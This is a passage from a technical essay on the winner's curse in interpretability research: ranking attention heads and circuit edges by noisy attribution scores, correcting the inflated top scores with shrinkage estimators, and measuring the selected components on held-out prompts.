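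The lowest scores are exaggerated too, which Simpson calls the loser's curse. When s = τ, the ten lowest of the 1,000 scores average −3.77τ, but the true effects behind them average −1.88τ. Someone who removes these heads because they seem to harm the model will get about half the expected improvement. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar case in neuroscience. When researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment, the neurons that started low appear to become more active afterward.

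Pruning, which means removing many components that seem unimportant, raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the true effects average 1.13τ instead of zero, again with a spread of τ and s = τ, and researchers remove the lower-scoring half. The scores of the removed half average roughly zero, so removing it looks harmless, but its true effects average 0.56τ.

Removing only components that score close to zero does not solve the problem, because a low score on a noisy test is weak evidence that a component does nothing. In the original model, where the true effects are centred on zero, a component that scores exactly zero has a true effect of zero on average, but the typical size of that effect, in either direction, is still 0.56τ when s = τ.

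### From oil leases to brain scans

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. In 1971, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three employees of the oil company Arco, tried to explain why companies had earned so little from the drilling rights they bought. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their job was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which Arco won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. They argued that when several companies estimate the value of the same tract, the highest bidder tends to be one that has overestimated it. A company's estimates can therefore be right on average across all tracts and still be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* develops a mathematical model of such auctions that supports this hypothesis and extends it to more general conditions.

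Thaler (1988) suggests a classroom version where a teacher auctions a jar of coins. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid will probably be above it. The jar is worth the same to everyone, so the auction corresponds to the case where every component has the same true effect and only the errors differ.

Smith and Winkler showed that even without rivals, a person who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest will be disappointed on average. They named this the optimizer's curse and proposed adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which gives the formula above when the distributions are normal. A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), mentions a paper with much the same analysis that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's.

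The closest precedent for choosing model components is a 2009 dispute in neuroscience. Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers often selected the voxels whose activity was most strongly related to something of interest, then used the same scans to report how strong the relationship was in those voxels.

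*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) examined correlations between personality tests and brain scans that seemed too high. Measurement error in both limits how strongly they can correlate. With typical reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.75, yet many papers reported higher ones. Survey responses covering 53 papers showed that 28 had selected voxels for their correlation with a personality measure and then reported the correlation from the same data.

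To show how selection can inflate correlations, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. They kept the voxels with a positive correlation at the 1% significance level and found that these correlations were very high. With only 10 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to pass this test, so every voxel that passes appears strongly correlated. They also searched 3,315 stocks over 10 trading days and found a set whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature at a weather station in Alaska.

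Using the same data both to select and to measure is called double dipping, or circular analysis. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues checked 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found circular analysis in 57 of them. They did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, because the distorted result was sometimes not essential and the distortion may have been small.

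Kriegeskorte and colleagues also showed how large this bias can be. They selected voxels using a whole dataset, then split the data into two halves, one to train a program that guessed which task a person was doing and one to test it. The program was right more than 90% of the time, but it did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers, because the test half had already influenced which voxels they selected. When they selected voxels without the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance.

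The distortion can occur even when the selected effect is real. In another simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, which correctly located the region. But the selected voxels also tended to have noise that favoured A, so the region appeared to respond more to A than to B. This false difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs. Someone studying a model would make the same mistake if they selected attention heads for their effect on one task, compared the heads' effects on two tasks using the same prompts, and concluded that the heads were specialised.

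Critics disagreed about how much of this was an error. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) argues that searching the whole brain for reliable correlations is a valid single-step procedure, and that the second test criticized in the survey was only a description of the results. This defends the claim that the correlations exist, but not their reported sizes, because a test can correctly identify the voxels that matter and still overestimate their correlations.

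Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed the combination of small samples and strict thresholds. Simpson's figures show how this combination inflates estimates. If the true effect is 0.6 and the standard error is 0.25, an estimate has to exceed 0.49 to be significant at the 5% level. About two thirds of trials pass, and their estimates average 0.74. With four times as many participants, nearly every trial passes and the average is almost exactly 0.6. Yarkoni's explanation is compatible with that of Vul and colleagues, because noise determines how large the inflation can be and reusing the data carries it into the reported result.

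*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lessons of this period to neural networks. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain responses to pictures of people, because they had not corrected for the number of voxels tested. The paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights, where some directions in the activations had a nominally significant correlation with whether a film review was positive or negative. It recommends reporting uncertainty and comparing results with those from randomised networks. It also argues that a harder problem than estimation error is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, which no amount of data from the same experiment would resolve.

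Scanning more people's brains is expensive, but researchers can usually run a model on new prompts cheaply. Using the same prompts both to select components and to measure their importance is therefore harder to excuse than reusing the same scans in brain imaging.

### The same formula in self-improving language models

The most direct test of the formula on language models concerns a model's instructions. In a self-improvement loop, a model proposes changes to its own instructions, scores each version on a small set of test questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the expected overstatement from the same normal model, with rewritten instructions in place of components. They then compare scores on the questions used for selection with accuracy on 600 separate questions.

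In the first round of each loop, where the theory applies most directly, the accepted versions scored above their true accuracy by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 selection questions, compared with the model's prediction of 9.0. The average was 3.2 points with 64 questions (predicted 3.8) and 0.1 with 256 (predicted 1.3). Individual tasks had errors of several points that these averages don't show. The loops reused the same questions every round, and by the end their scores exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

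Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test on attention heads or neurons, where the distribution of true effects may be quite different. The distribution affects the normal formula's accuracy even for instructions. Hu and Tang found that most rewrites after the first round made the model slightly worse and a few were disastrous. Those few increase τ without producing any better winners, so the formula attributes too much of a winner's lead to real differences and underestimates the winner's curse. The same formula overestimated the curse in the earlier example with ten very large effects, because the extreme values there were the winners themselves.

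## Shrinking the scores toward a common value

The conditional-mean formula estimates how much of a high score is real, but it requires both the standard error s and the spread τ of the true effects. Researchers never observe the true effects, so they have to guess τ or estimate it from the scores. Shrinkage methods differ mainly in how they do this.

### How much to shrink

The simplest method moves every score the same fraction of the way toward a target μ:

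θ̃ = (1 − w)·θ̂ + w·μ

With w = 0.25 and a target of zero, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.30. This assumes nothing about the true effects, but someone has to choose w.

The best choice balances two errors. Shrinking multiplies the sampling error by 1 − w, but it adds an error of w·(μ − θ) because the true effect is not at the target. If the true effects vary around μ with standard deviation τ, the average squared error is

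(1 − w)²s² + w²τ²

which is smallest at w = s²/(s² + τ²). This is the same amount of shrinkage as in the conditional-mean formula, but the calculation works for any distribution with that spread, normal or not. With s = τ, the best weight is one half, and it halves the average squared error.

The James–Stein estimator, published in 1961, calculates the weight from the scores. For N components and a target of zero, it is

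θ̃ᵢ = (1 − (N − 2)s²/Σθ̂ⱼ²)·θ̂ᵢ

The formula assumes independent, normally distributed errors with the same known standard error. If 144 heads have a standard error of 0.1 and their squared scores add up to 2.88, the formula multiplies every score by 1 − 1.42/2.88, or about 0.51. With at least three components, the shrunken scores have a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true effects are.

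That guarantee covers only the total squared error. In the earlier example, where ten of 1,000 components have effects of 8 standard errors, James–Stein shrinkage lowers the total by about 60%, mostly by pulling the scores of the 990 components with no effect toward zero. But it underestimates the effect of each of the other ten, the components a researcher would change, by about 5 standard errors.

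In *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, Hausser and Strimmer (2008) use a more general weight, the sum of the error variances divided by the sum of the squared distances between the scores and their targets. They used it to estimate the frequencies of 1,000 categories, sometimes from only 10 observations. This weight, calculated from the data, did well in all four simulated settings, while some methods that fixed the strength of the prior in advance did very well in two and failed completely in another.

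Empirical Bayes gives each component its own weight. The scores vary because the true effects differ and because of sampling error, so subtracting the average error variance from the variance of the scores leaves an estimate of τ²:

τ̂² = max(0, variance of the scores − average of sᵢ²)

wᵢ = sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + τ̂²)

If the scores have a variance of 0.02 and the average error variance is 0.01, then τ̂² = 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 and τ̂ = 0.1. With 144 normally distributed scores, the typical error in their variance is about 12%, which is small enough for τ̂² to be useful. With only ten scores, the typical error is 47%, and τ̂² would be very unreliable.

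The variance has to be computed from all the scores, including those of components nobody intends to change. The ten highest scores out of 1,000 lie close together, so a variance computed from them alone would make the true effects appear nearly equal.

### When a few effects are very large

Tweedie's formula makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of true effects. It was Bradley Efron who, in 2011, promoted it as a remedy for selection bias. If f is the density of the scores across all components, and the errors are normal with standard error s, then

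E[θ | θ̂] = θ̂ + s² · (d/dθ̂) log f(θ̂)

The formula follows from writing f as a sum of bell curves, one centred on each possible true effect θ and weighted by how common that effect is. Differentiating each curve multiplies it by (θ − θ̂)/s². Dividing the slope of f by f therefore gives the average of (θ − θ̂)/s² over the true effects that could have produced the score. Multiplying by s² and adding θ̂ gives the formula.

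Suppose s = 0.1 and, around a score of 0.50, the number of components halves with each 0.1 increase in score. The slope of log f is then −6.9, and the formula lowers the score by 0.01 × 6.9, to about 0.43. That slope is hard to estimate because the estimated density is roughest at the top of the list, where scores are few and the correction matters most.

A prior that allows for many useless components avoids this problem. In a spike-and-slab prior, most components have an effect of exactly zero (the spike) and the rest have effects drawn from a wide normal distribution (the slab). The estimated effect is the score after ordinary shrinkage toward zero, multiplied by the probability that the component has any effect.

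For the example with ten large effects, take a prior in which 1% of components have an effect and those effects have a standard deviation of 8 standard errors. The following estimates are in standard errors:

| Score | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with one normal prior | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Estimate with a spike-and-slab prior | 0.2 | 3.0 | 7.9 |

The spike-and-slab prior shrinks a score almost to zero if luck could easily produce it, and leaves a score of 8 nearly unchanged. Researchers would have to estimate the 1% and the width of the slab from the scores. Nonparametric maximum likelihood doesn't require choosing a shape for the prior. It uses a fine grid of possible true effects and gives them the weights that make the observed scores most probable.

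Local shrinkage has a similar purpose but needs less computation. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a short version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, and Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) developed it in a longer paper with the same title. They work on A/B tests at Meta, in which the company tries a change on some users and compares them with others. Their method shrinks toward zero but replaces τ² with (θ̂² + τ²)/4, so a higher score gets a wider prior. The score then moves toward zero by

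4s²|θ̂|/(θ̂² + τ² + 4s²)

The amount that local shrinkage subtracts from a score never exceeds one standard error and approaches zero for very high scores. When s = τ, ordinary shrinkage halves every score, while local shrinkage reduces a score of 1τ to 0.33τ, 3τ to 2.1τ and 8τ to 7.5τ.

In simulations, Mudd and colleagues found that ordinary shrinkage was best when its normal prior was correct. When the true effects had very heavy tails, it did worse than no shrinkage, while local shrinkage still improved on the raw estimates. They also compared the methods on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. Measured against the second run, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute error by 12% and local shrinkage by 21%. The shorter paper also reports that uncorrected 90% intervals had 92% coverage, so selection bias was probably mild in this sample.

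Because local shrinkage protects large effects, it makes a weaker correction when the high scores are mostly luck. In the earlier example with s = τ, the ten highest scores average 3.77τ but should average 1.88τ. Local shrinkage lowers a score of 3.77τ only to about 2.99τ, which removes less than half of the excess.

Mudd and colleagues also prove that, with a correct prior, the estimates need no further adjustment for selection when each experiment tests a different change. The same applies to a researcher who scores many heads and keeps the best, but not to one who tests a single head on many samples of prompts and reports only the samples in which the head scored highly.

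### Why shrinkage often leaves the choice unchanged

Suppose every component has the same standard error, and researchers shrink all the scores toward the same target. The weight w is then the same for every component, and for any two components A and B,

θ̃_A − θ̃_B = (1 − w)(θ̂_A − θ̂_B)

As long as w is below 1, the component with the higher score also has the higher estimate, so shrinkage doesn't change which components are in the top k. In the example with s = τ, shrinkage corrects the reported average for the top ten, but the regret stays at 0.78τ.

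A more elaborate prior does not help. Differentiating Tweedie's formula shows that the estimate changes with the score at the rate

(variance of θ given θ̂)/s²

A variance cannot be negative, so a higher score never gives a lower estimate, whatever the distribution of true effects, including a spike-and-slab prior. Local shrinkage only approximates a Bayesian estimate, but its estimates also rise steadily with the score. When components have equal errors and a common prior, the raw ranking is already the best ranking the scores can provide.

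Shrinkage can still change which components a researcher keeps if the rule isn't "the highest k". If scores are shrunk halfway toward zero and the threshold stays at 0.3, a component needs a raw score above 0.6 to qualify, so the list gets shorter. Shrinking toward a value other than zero can also change a ranking by absolute value. Scores of 0.40 and −0.45, shrunk halfway toward an average of 0.10, become 0.25 and about −0.18, so the first now ranks higher.

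### Unequal errors can change the ranking

Components usually have unequal standard errors, even when researchers score them all on the same prompts, because some effects vary more from prompt to prompt. Suppose the true effects are spread around zero with τ = 0.20, and two heads have these scores:

| Head | Score | Standard error | Fraction kept, τ²/(τ² + s²) | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
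| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04/0.13 = 0.31 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04/0.0425 = 0.94 | 0.38 |

Shrinking the scores moves head B above head A. An effect of 0.50 would be unusually large in this population, and A's score is so noisy that luck is the more likely explanation. A would need a score of about 1.22 to match B. A could still be the better choice, but under this model there is only about a 10% chance that its true effect is larger than B's.

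Choosing the k components with the highest shrunken estimates maximizes the expected total effect if the prior is right. This method would have helped in titotal's simulation of charities, where the half with noisy estimates and the half with precise estimates had the same distribution of true effects.

The standard errors are also estimates, and they can be badly wrong for rarely active features. For example, the earlier feature that adds 1 logit on 2% of prompts has a 13% chance of being inactive on all 100 prompts in a sample. Its score would be zero on every prompt, so its estimated standard error would also be zero, and empirical Bayes would treat its effect as exactly zero.

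### When larger effects are noisier

The two-head calculation assumes that a component's standard error is unrelated to its true effect. Méloux and colleagues' measurements suggest that the two are related, since the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean. If this holds for large and small effects alike, the most important edges are also the noisiest, and empirical Bayes shrinks them the most.

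To see what can go wrong, suppose that the standard error is a fixed fraction c of the true effect, so s = cθ. Even if a score is exactly right, shrinking it toward zero gives

θ̃ = θτ²/(τ² + c²θ²)

The shrunken score rises with θ up to θ = τ/c and then falls. With τ = 0.3 and c = 0.5, scores that exactly match true effects of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 shrink to 0.28, 0.30 and 0.26, so the largest effect ranks last.

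How much this matters depends on the noise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives c = 0.05, and the ranking reverses only for effects above 20τ, so the problem is negligible. If the standard deviation is twice the mean, as it could be for some gradient scores, averaging over 25 prompts gives c = 0.4, and the ranking reverses for effects above 2.5τ, which a few top components could well exceed.

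In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?*, Aryal (2026) found this problem in continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. Elastic weight consolidation counters this by holding each weight (a learned parameter) near its old value, more strongly if the weight seems important. The method uses the weight's Fisher information F as its measure of importance. F is the average of g² over many examples, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a label sampled from the model.

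The proof that standard empirical Bayes shrinks the largest of these estimates most is short. The variance of g² is E[g⁴] − F², which equals (κ − 1)F², where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of g are (3 for a normal distribution). The average over n examples therefore has a standard error of

s = F·√((κ − 1)/n)

If the gradients are normally distributed and there are 200 examples, s is 10% of F. If κ is similar for all weights, the weights with the largest F have the largest errors, so the rule moves them furthest toward the average.

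Aryal tested shrinkage on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels rearranged differently. Fixed shrinkage moved each importance estimate a quarter of the way toward the average of its group of weights. The table gives the final accuracy over all tasks without shrinkage and the change in percentage points with each method, averaged over ten runs:

| Examples used to estimate importance | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
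|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without shrinkage | 61.7% | 75.8% | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Change with fixed shrinkage | +19.6 | +6.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Change with empirical Bayes | +15.9 | +4.2 | −1.2 | −1.3 |

Shrinking with a fixed weight helped a lot when the estimates were noisy and made no clear difference once they were precise. Empirical Bayes correctly shrank less as the number of examples grew, but it did worse than the fixed weight at every sample size. Aryal suggests this may be because it shrinks the largest estimates most, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

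The task was to protect weights, not to choose components to ablate. Every importance estimate affects how well the network retains old tasks, so correcting the sizes of the estimates can improve accuracy even if their order stays the same. Fixed shrinkage corrects the sizes while preserving the ranking within each group. The 19.6-point gain here therefore does not imply any gain for someone who only needs the top ten components.

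On a series of image-classification tasks where the network forgot little, however, shrinkage with the same fixed weight lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points in all four settings, mainly because the network learned new tasks less well. These experiments used only small networks and five runs per setting, and none of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

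Aryal proposes shrinking the logarithms of the estimates instead. When the error is proportional to the effect, its size on the log scale is roughly the same for every component, so one weight suits them all. Converted back, the estimate is

θ̃ = θ̂^(1 − w) · G^w

where G is the geometric mean of the group. Aryal did not test this. It requires positive scores, so it would not work directly for heads with effects of either sign. It also preserves the ranking within each group, because the same w applies to every estimate. It would avoid the damage that standard empirical Bayes can do to the ranking, but it would not improve on the raw order.

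Another remedy works for scores of either sign. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, lets the target and the spread depend on the standard error. If the true effects are normal for each value of s, with mean μ(s) and standard deviation τ(s), the estimate is

θ̃ = [s²·μ(s) + τ(s)²·θ̂]/[s² + τ(s)²]

One can estimate μ(s) by regressing the scores on their standard errors. The variance of the scores around that regression, minus s², estimates τ(s)².

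This can reverse the result for heads A and B. Suppose heads with a standard error near 0.30 have an average effect of 0.40, heads with a standard error near 0.05 have an average effect of zero, and τ is 0.20 in both groups. A's estimate becomes 0.43 and B's stays at 0.38, so A is the better choice. Plotting the estimates against their standard errors before shrinking the scores would reveal such a pattern.

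If the standard error is always the same fraction c of the effect, τ(s) is proportional to s. With a target of zero, the formula then multiplies every score by 1/(1 + c²), and the ranking stays the same. For example, with c = 0.5, effects of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 become 0.32, 0.48 and 0.80.

Chen applied the method to estimates of how likely children from poor families are to prosper, depending on the American neighbourhood where they grow up. Neighbourhoods with few poor families had noisier estimates but, on average, better outcomes. Standard shrinkage pulled their estimates too low, and for a few of the 15 outcome measures it selected worse neighbourhoods than the raw estimates did. In simulations based on these data, standard shrinkage achieved an average of 70% of the possible reduction in squared error, and as little as 40% for some measures. Chen's preferred version, which combines the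 method with nonparametric maximum likelihood, achieved over 90% for every measure.

### What to shrink toward

Zero is a natural target for head and edge scores, since most heads and edges seem to have little effect on any one behaviour. But some scores, such as Kramár and colleagues', are averages of absolute effects, which noise alone makes positive. The mean score of comparable components would be a better target for these.

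Shrinking each head's score toward its layer's mean makes sense if layers really differ, for example if late heads affect the output more than early ones. Using a different target for each layer can change the ranking even when all standard errors are equal. Suppose one head scores 0.30 in a layer with a mean of zero, and another scores 0.28 in a layer with a mean of 0.20. Shrinking both halfway toward their layer's mean gives 0.15 and 0.24, so the second head moves ahead. This helps if the layer means are informative, but it can rank an important head too low when the rest of its layer is inactive.

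Component types raise a similar issue. An MLP layer usually does more than a single head, so a common target would pull their scores toward each other for no good reason. Hausser and Strimmer note that their method can use several targets with different weights. But small groups make these weights unreliable. A layer of GPT-2 small has only 12 heads, so an estimate of the variance of their scores is typically off by about 43%. One compromise is to give each layer its own mean but estimate a single τ from all the layers.

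Researchers should choose the target before seeing which components it moves up the ranking. Otherwise, they could try several targets and keep the one that ranks their favourite head first.

### Errors that components share

Empirical Bayes usually assumes that the errors of different components are independent. If all the errors have correlation ρ because the components share the same prompts, part of the error raises or lowers every score together. This shared part adds nothing to the variance between scores, but the usual formula still subtracts it. On average, the result is

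τ̂² ≈ τ² − ρs²

With s = τ and ρ = 0.5, the estimate is half of τ². The rule then keeps a third of each component's difference from the average, when it should keep two thirds. If ρ were close to 1, τ̂² would usually be zero and the rule would set every score to the average, even though the raw ranking would be almost perfect.

A simple fix is to subtract the average effect of all components on each prompt from each component's effect on it, and calculate the standard errors from these differences. This removes any error that shifts all the scores equally. Some shared error would remain, because the choice of prompts shifts the scores of important edges more than those of unimportant ones, as Wu and colleagues found. The average score also still contains shared error, which shrinking toward the average cannot correct.

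Empirical Bayes shrinks scores too little when gradient errors repeat across prompts. If attribution patching overestimates a head's effect on every prompt, the error adds to the variance between heads but not to the head's standard error, so the method treats it as a real difference. As the number of prompts grows, the standard errors approach zero and so does the shrinkage, which leaves the bias in the scores.

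### Attempts on language models

Méloux and colleagues suggest replacing the simple average of an edge's scores with a shrinkage estimator, but only as future work. They also suggest penalising edges whose effects vary widely between prompts. Since then, nobody appears to have shrunk the attribution scores of heads, neurons or edges in a language model and tested whether this improves the choice of components.

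*CIRCUS* (2026) tries to make circuits more stable in another way. It calculates attributions between features once, prunes the resulting graph under many settings, and scores each edge by the share of settings that keep it. These scores show which edges depend on arbitrary choices in the analysis. But every setting uses the same attributions, so if sampling error inflates an edge's attribution, every setting is more likely to keep that edge.

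In the closest example of shrinkage, Zhang and colleagues applied it to the errors in attribution scores instead of to the scores themselves. They wanted to predict which heads' gradient estimates would be furthest off, so that they could patch those heads exactly. For a head with n exact measurements, the prediction gives a weight of n/(n + 5) to that head's own record of errors and the rest to the average over all heads. The head's own record therefore gets half the weight after 5 measurements and 90% after 45.

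The baseline for this procedure was patching the heads with the largest gradient scores, using the same projected compute for 10,000 prompts. With 16 exact measurements per prompt, the procedure's error was 12% lower than the baseline's in the best of six combinations of model and task and 29% higher in the worst. This comparison tests the whole procedure, so it does not show whether shrinkage helped.

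Shrinking might have been useful for the corrections that Zhang and colleagues added to the average scores, but they did not use it there. They prove that a correction reduces a head's error only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of that error. Shrinking the corrections toward zero would make them less likely to overshoot, but it could not fix a correction with the wrong sign.

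## Measuring the chosen components on fresh prompts, and other corrections

Shrinkage depends on a guess about how the true effects are distributed, and a wrong guess leaves the top scores too high or too low. Researchers can correct the scores without this guess by choosing the components on some prompts and then measuring them on held-out prompts, which played no part in the choice.

### Choosing on one half, measuring on the other

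The simplest version is sample splitting:

1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves before scoring anything.
2. Score every component on the first half and keep the top k.
3. Intervene on those k components on the second half.
4. Report the average effect from the second half only.

The first half determines the list. The sampling errors in the second half are independent of that list, so they average out to zero for the chosen components, as they would for any others. If θ̂ⱼ⁽²⁾ is the average effect of component j on the second half, then for every chosen component

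E[θ̂ⱼ⁽²⁾ | first half] = θⱼ

The held-out average is therefore unbiased for the chosen components, including any chosen by luck. This is true for any distribution of true effects, and ordinary standard errors and confidence intervals from the second half are also valid. A researcher can even look at plots of the first half and choose components by judgement instead of a formula. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) lists this among the advantages of splitting.

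### What the split costs

Choosing on half the prompts multiplies the standard error by √2, so the choice gets worse. The table returns to the example with 1,000 components and ten chosen, with all effects in units of τ, the spread of the true effects:

| Standard error with all prompts | True effect of chosen ten, all prompts | True effect of chosen ten, half the prompts | Regret, all prompts | Regret, half the prompts |
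|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2τ | 1.19 | 0.89 | 1.47 | 1.78 |
| τ | 1.88 | 1.54 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| τ/2 | 2.38 | 2.18 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| τ/4 | 2.59 | 2.51 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

With s = τ, a researcher who splits the prompts gets an honest estimate of a list that is worth 18% less.

Berman and colleagues show that when two options' true effects differ by Δ, splitting raises the expected regret from Δ·Φ(−Δ/(s√2)) to Δ·Φ(−Δ/(2s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For heads A and B, splitting raises it only from 0.018 to 0.020 logits, because the choice was already close to chance. If the gap between them were 0.2, splitting would double the regret from 0.016 to 0.032.

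Using more of the prompts for choosing improves the choice but makes the held-out estimate noisier. With s = τ, moving from an even split to one that uses 80% of the prompts for choosing raises the true effect of the chosen ten from 1.54τ to 1.78τ. It also raises the standard error of their held-out average from 0.45τ to 0.71τ, assuming independent errors.

### Swapping the halves

Cross-fitting uses every prompt both to choose components and to measure them. Researchers choose a list of components on the first half of the prompts and measure it on the second, then swap the halves and average the two results. Each list is therefore measured only on prompts that were not used to choose it.

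The components chosen from the two halves may differ, which changes the meaning of the average. If head A ranks first in one half and head B in the other, cross-fitting estimates the average of their effects, (0.50 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475, which is not the effect of either head. In the example with 1,000 components and s = τ, the two lists of ten would share fewer than one component on average.

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) analyze such an average in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*. They work at Netflix, where a decision rule determines which version of a product wins an A/B test. They divide the users in each test into P equal parts, apply the rule to all parts but one, measure the winner on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. The average of these measurements is an unbiased estimate of the average effect of applying the rule to a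 fraction (P − 1)/P of the data.

That is slightly less than the rule would achieve with all the data. With s = τ, the ten components chosen on all the prompts have an average true effect of 1.88τ. Cross-fitting would give 1.54τ on average with two parts, 1.78τ with five and 1.83τ with ten. Using more parts brings the estimate closer to 1.88τ but requires more rounds of selection. These rounds need no new runs of the model if researchers have stored every component's effect on every prompt.

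Cross-fitting is therefore better suited to judging a selection method than to judging one particular list. Chou and colleagues used it that way on 123 past tests and estimated that a new decision rule would raise cumulative returns by 33%, and Netflix then adopted the rule. Interpretability researchers could use it to compare ways of ranking heads. Chou and colleagues also point out that adding more experiments of the same size doesn't reduce the winner's curse. By the same logic, repeating a head search on 50 behaviours, with 100 prompts each, would make the average result more precise but still inflated.

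The usual standard error for cross-fitting can be too small because it treats the estimates from the two halves of the data as independent. Berman and colleagues show this with two options that have equal true effects. An upward error in the first half can make an option win there. If the same option also wins in the second half, its effect is measured on the first half, where the same error raises it. In this example, the two estimates have a correlation of 1/π, about 0.32. The variance of their average is 1 + 1/π times what the usual formula gives, so the reported standard error is about 13% too small.

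### When k or a threshold is tuned as well

Researchers often don't know in advance how many components to change. They might try lists of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 components, measure each list on the held-out prompts, and keep the best. This second selection brings back the winner's curse on a smaller scale. If ten lists had equal true effects and independent errors, the best list's measured effect would exceed its true effect by about 1.54 standard errors on average. Lists that share most of their components have correlated errors, so the excess would be smaller.

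To keep the final measurement separate from selection, researchers can split the prompts into three sets. They rank the components on the first, choose the number to select (k) or the score threshold on the second, and measure the final list on the third. If they fix k in advance or tune it by cross-fitting within the selection prompts, they need only two sets, one for selection and one for the final measurement.

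The same problem arises less visibly when a researcher measures the effect of the listed components on the held-out prompts, finds it disappointing, changes the scoring method and tries again. After several rounds, the researcher has partly used the held-out prompts to choose the list. Keeping a final set of prompts unused until the analysis is finished would prevent this.

### Prompts that are not really fresh

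Random splitting doesn't make the halves independent if both contain the same few templates. In the earlier example, the effects have a variance of 1 across prompts, a fifth of it due to the template, and the 100 prompts come from 5 templates. After a random split, each half has 50 prompts and all 5 templates. The error variance of each half's average is 0.2/5 = 0.04 from the templates plus 0.8/50 = 0.016 from the individual prompts. The template error is the same in both halves and makes up 71% of each half's error variance.

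Suppose none of 144 heads has any effect on average across all possible wordings. The top head on the first half will still score about 2.63 × √0.056 = 0.62 logits there and about 0.44 on the second half, which a researcher would probably take as a successful replication. Assigning each template entirely to one half removes the error that the halves share, but 5 templates are too few to do this well. If the conclusion concerns only those 5 templates, the 0.44 is a real effect and a random split is fine.

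Repeated prompts cause a similar problem. A network with fixed weights gives the same output each time it receives the same prompt, so a copy adds no information. If researchers enlarge a dataset by copying prompts and then split it, some prompts will appear in both halves. Rerunning a prompt generator with the same random seed is worse, because the second dataset is identical to the first and reproduces its errors exactly.

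A generator may also have only a few names and objects to combine. If it can produce only 200 different prompts, one can run all of them and have no sampling error for that family. For a claim about a broader range of prompts, the 200 are themselves a sample, and both halves share their sampling error. With 100 random draws from the generator in each half, about a third of the winner's excess would carry over to the held-out average.

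Held-out prompts must also come from the same distribution as the selection prompts. If a researcher chooses heads on short sentences and tests them on long ones, the heads' measured effects may fall because of the winner's curse or because the heads matter less in long sentences, and the researcher cannot distinguish the two from this test.

### Re-scoring with the same approximation

Splitting the prompts cannot remove an error that recurs on every prompt. Suppose attribution patching makes such an error for each component, independent of the true effect and with a spread of τ/2, and that there are enough prompts to make sampling error negligible. The ten highest of 1,000 gradient scores will average 2.98τ, but those components' true effects will average 2.38τ. A sampling error of τ/2 would produce the same two averages, but here, scoring the ten with gradients on fresh prompts would give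 2.98τ again.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove a result of this kind for a common method in business and public policy. Analysts fit a model that predicts the outcome of each possible action, use it to find the best policy, and use a predictive model again to estimate what the policy would achieve. Even if they fit the second model on separate data, the expected estimate is

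true value of the policy + average prediction error on the actions it chooses

where the prediction error belongs to the second model. Separate data make the random part of this error independent of the choice. But if both models overrate the same actions, the policy will tend to choose those actions and the second model will confirm the choice.

Their simplest example has one adjustable treatment, t, between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line to a maximum of 1 at t = 0.9, then drops to 0 at t = 1. Analysts fit a straight line through the origin to unlimited data. The line fits well almost everywhere, with a typical error of 0.18, but it keeps rising, so the analysts choose t = 1, where the predicted outcome is 0.95 and the true outcome is 0. Splitting the data doesn't help because both halves give the same line.

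A model flexible enough to include the truth can fail too. Analysts usually regularise such models, pulling their coefficients toward zero to keep them stable, and Bastani and colleagues show that this can produce the same bias in every sample.

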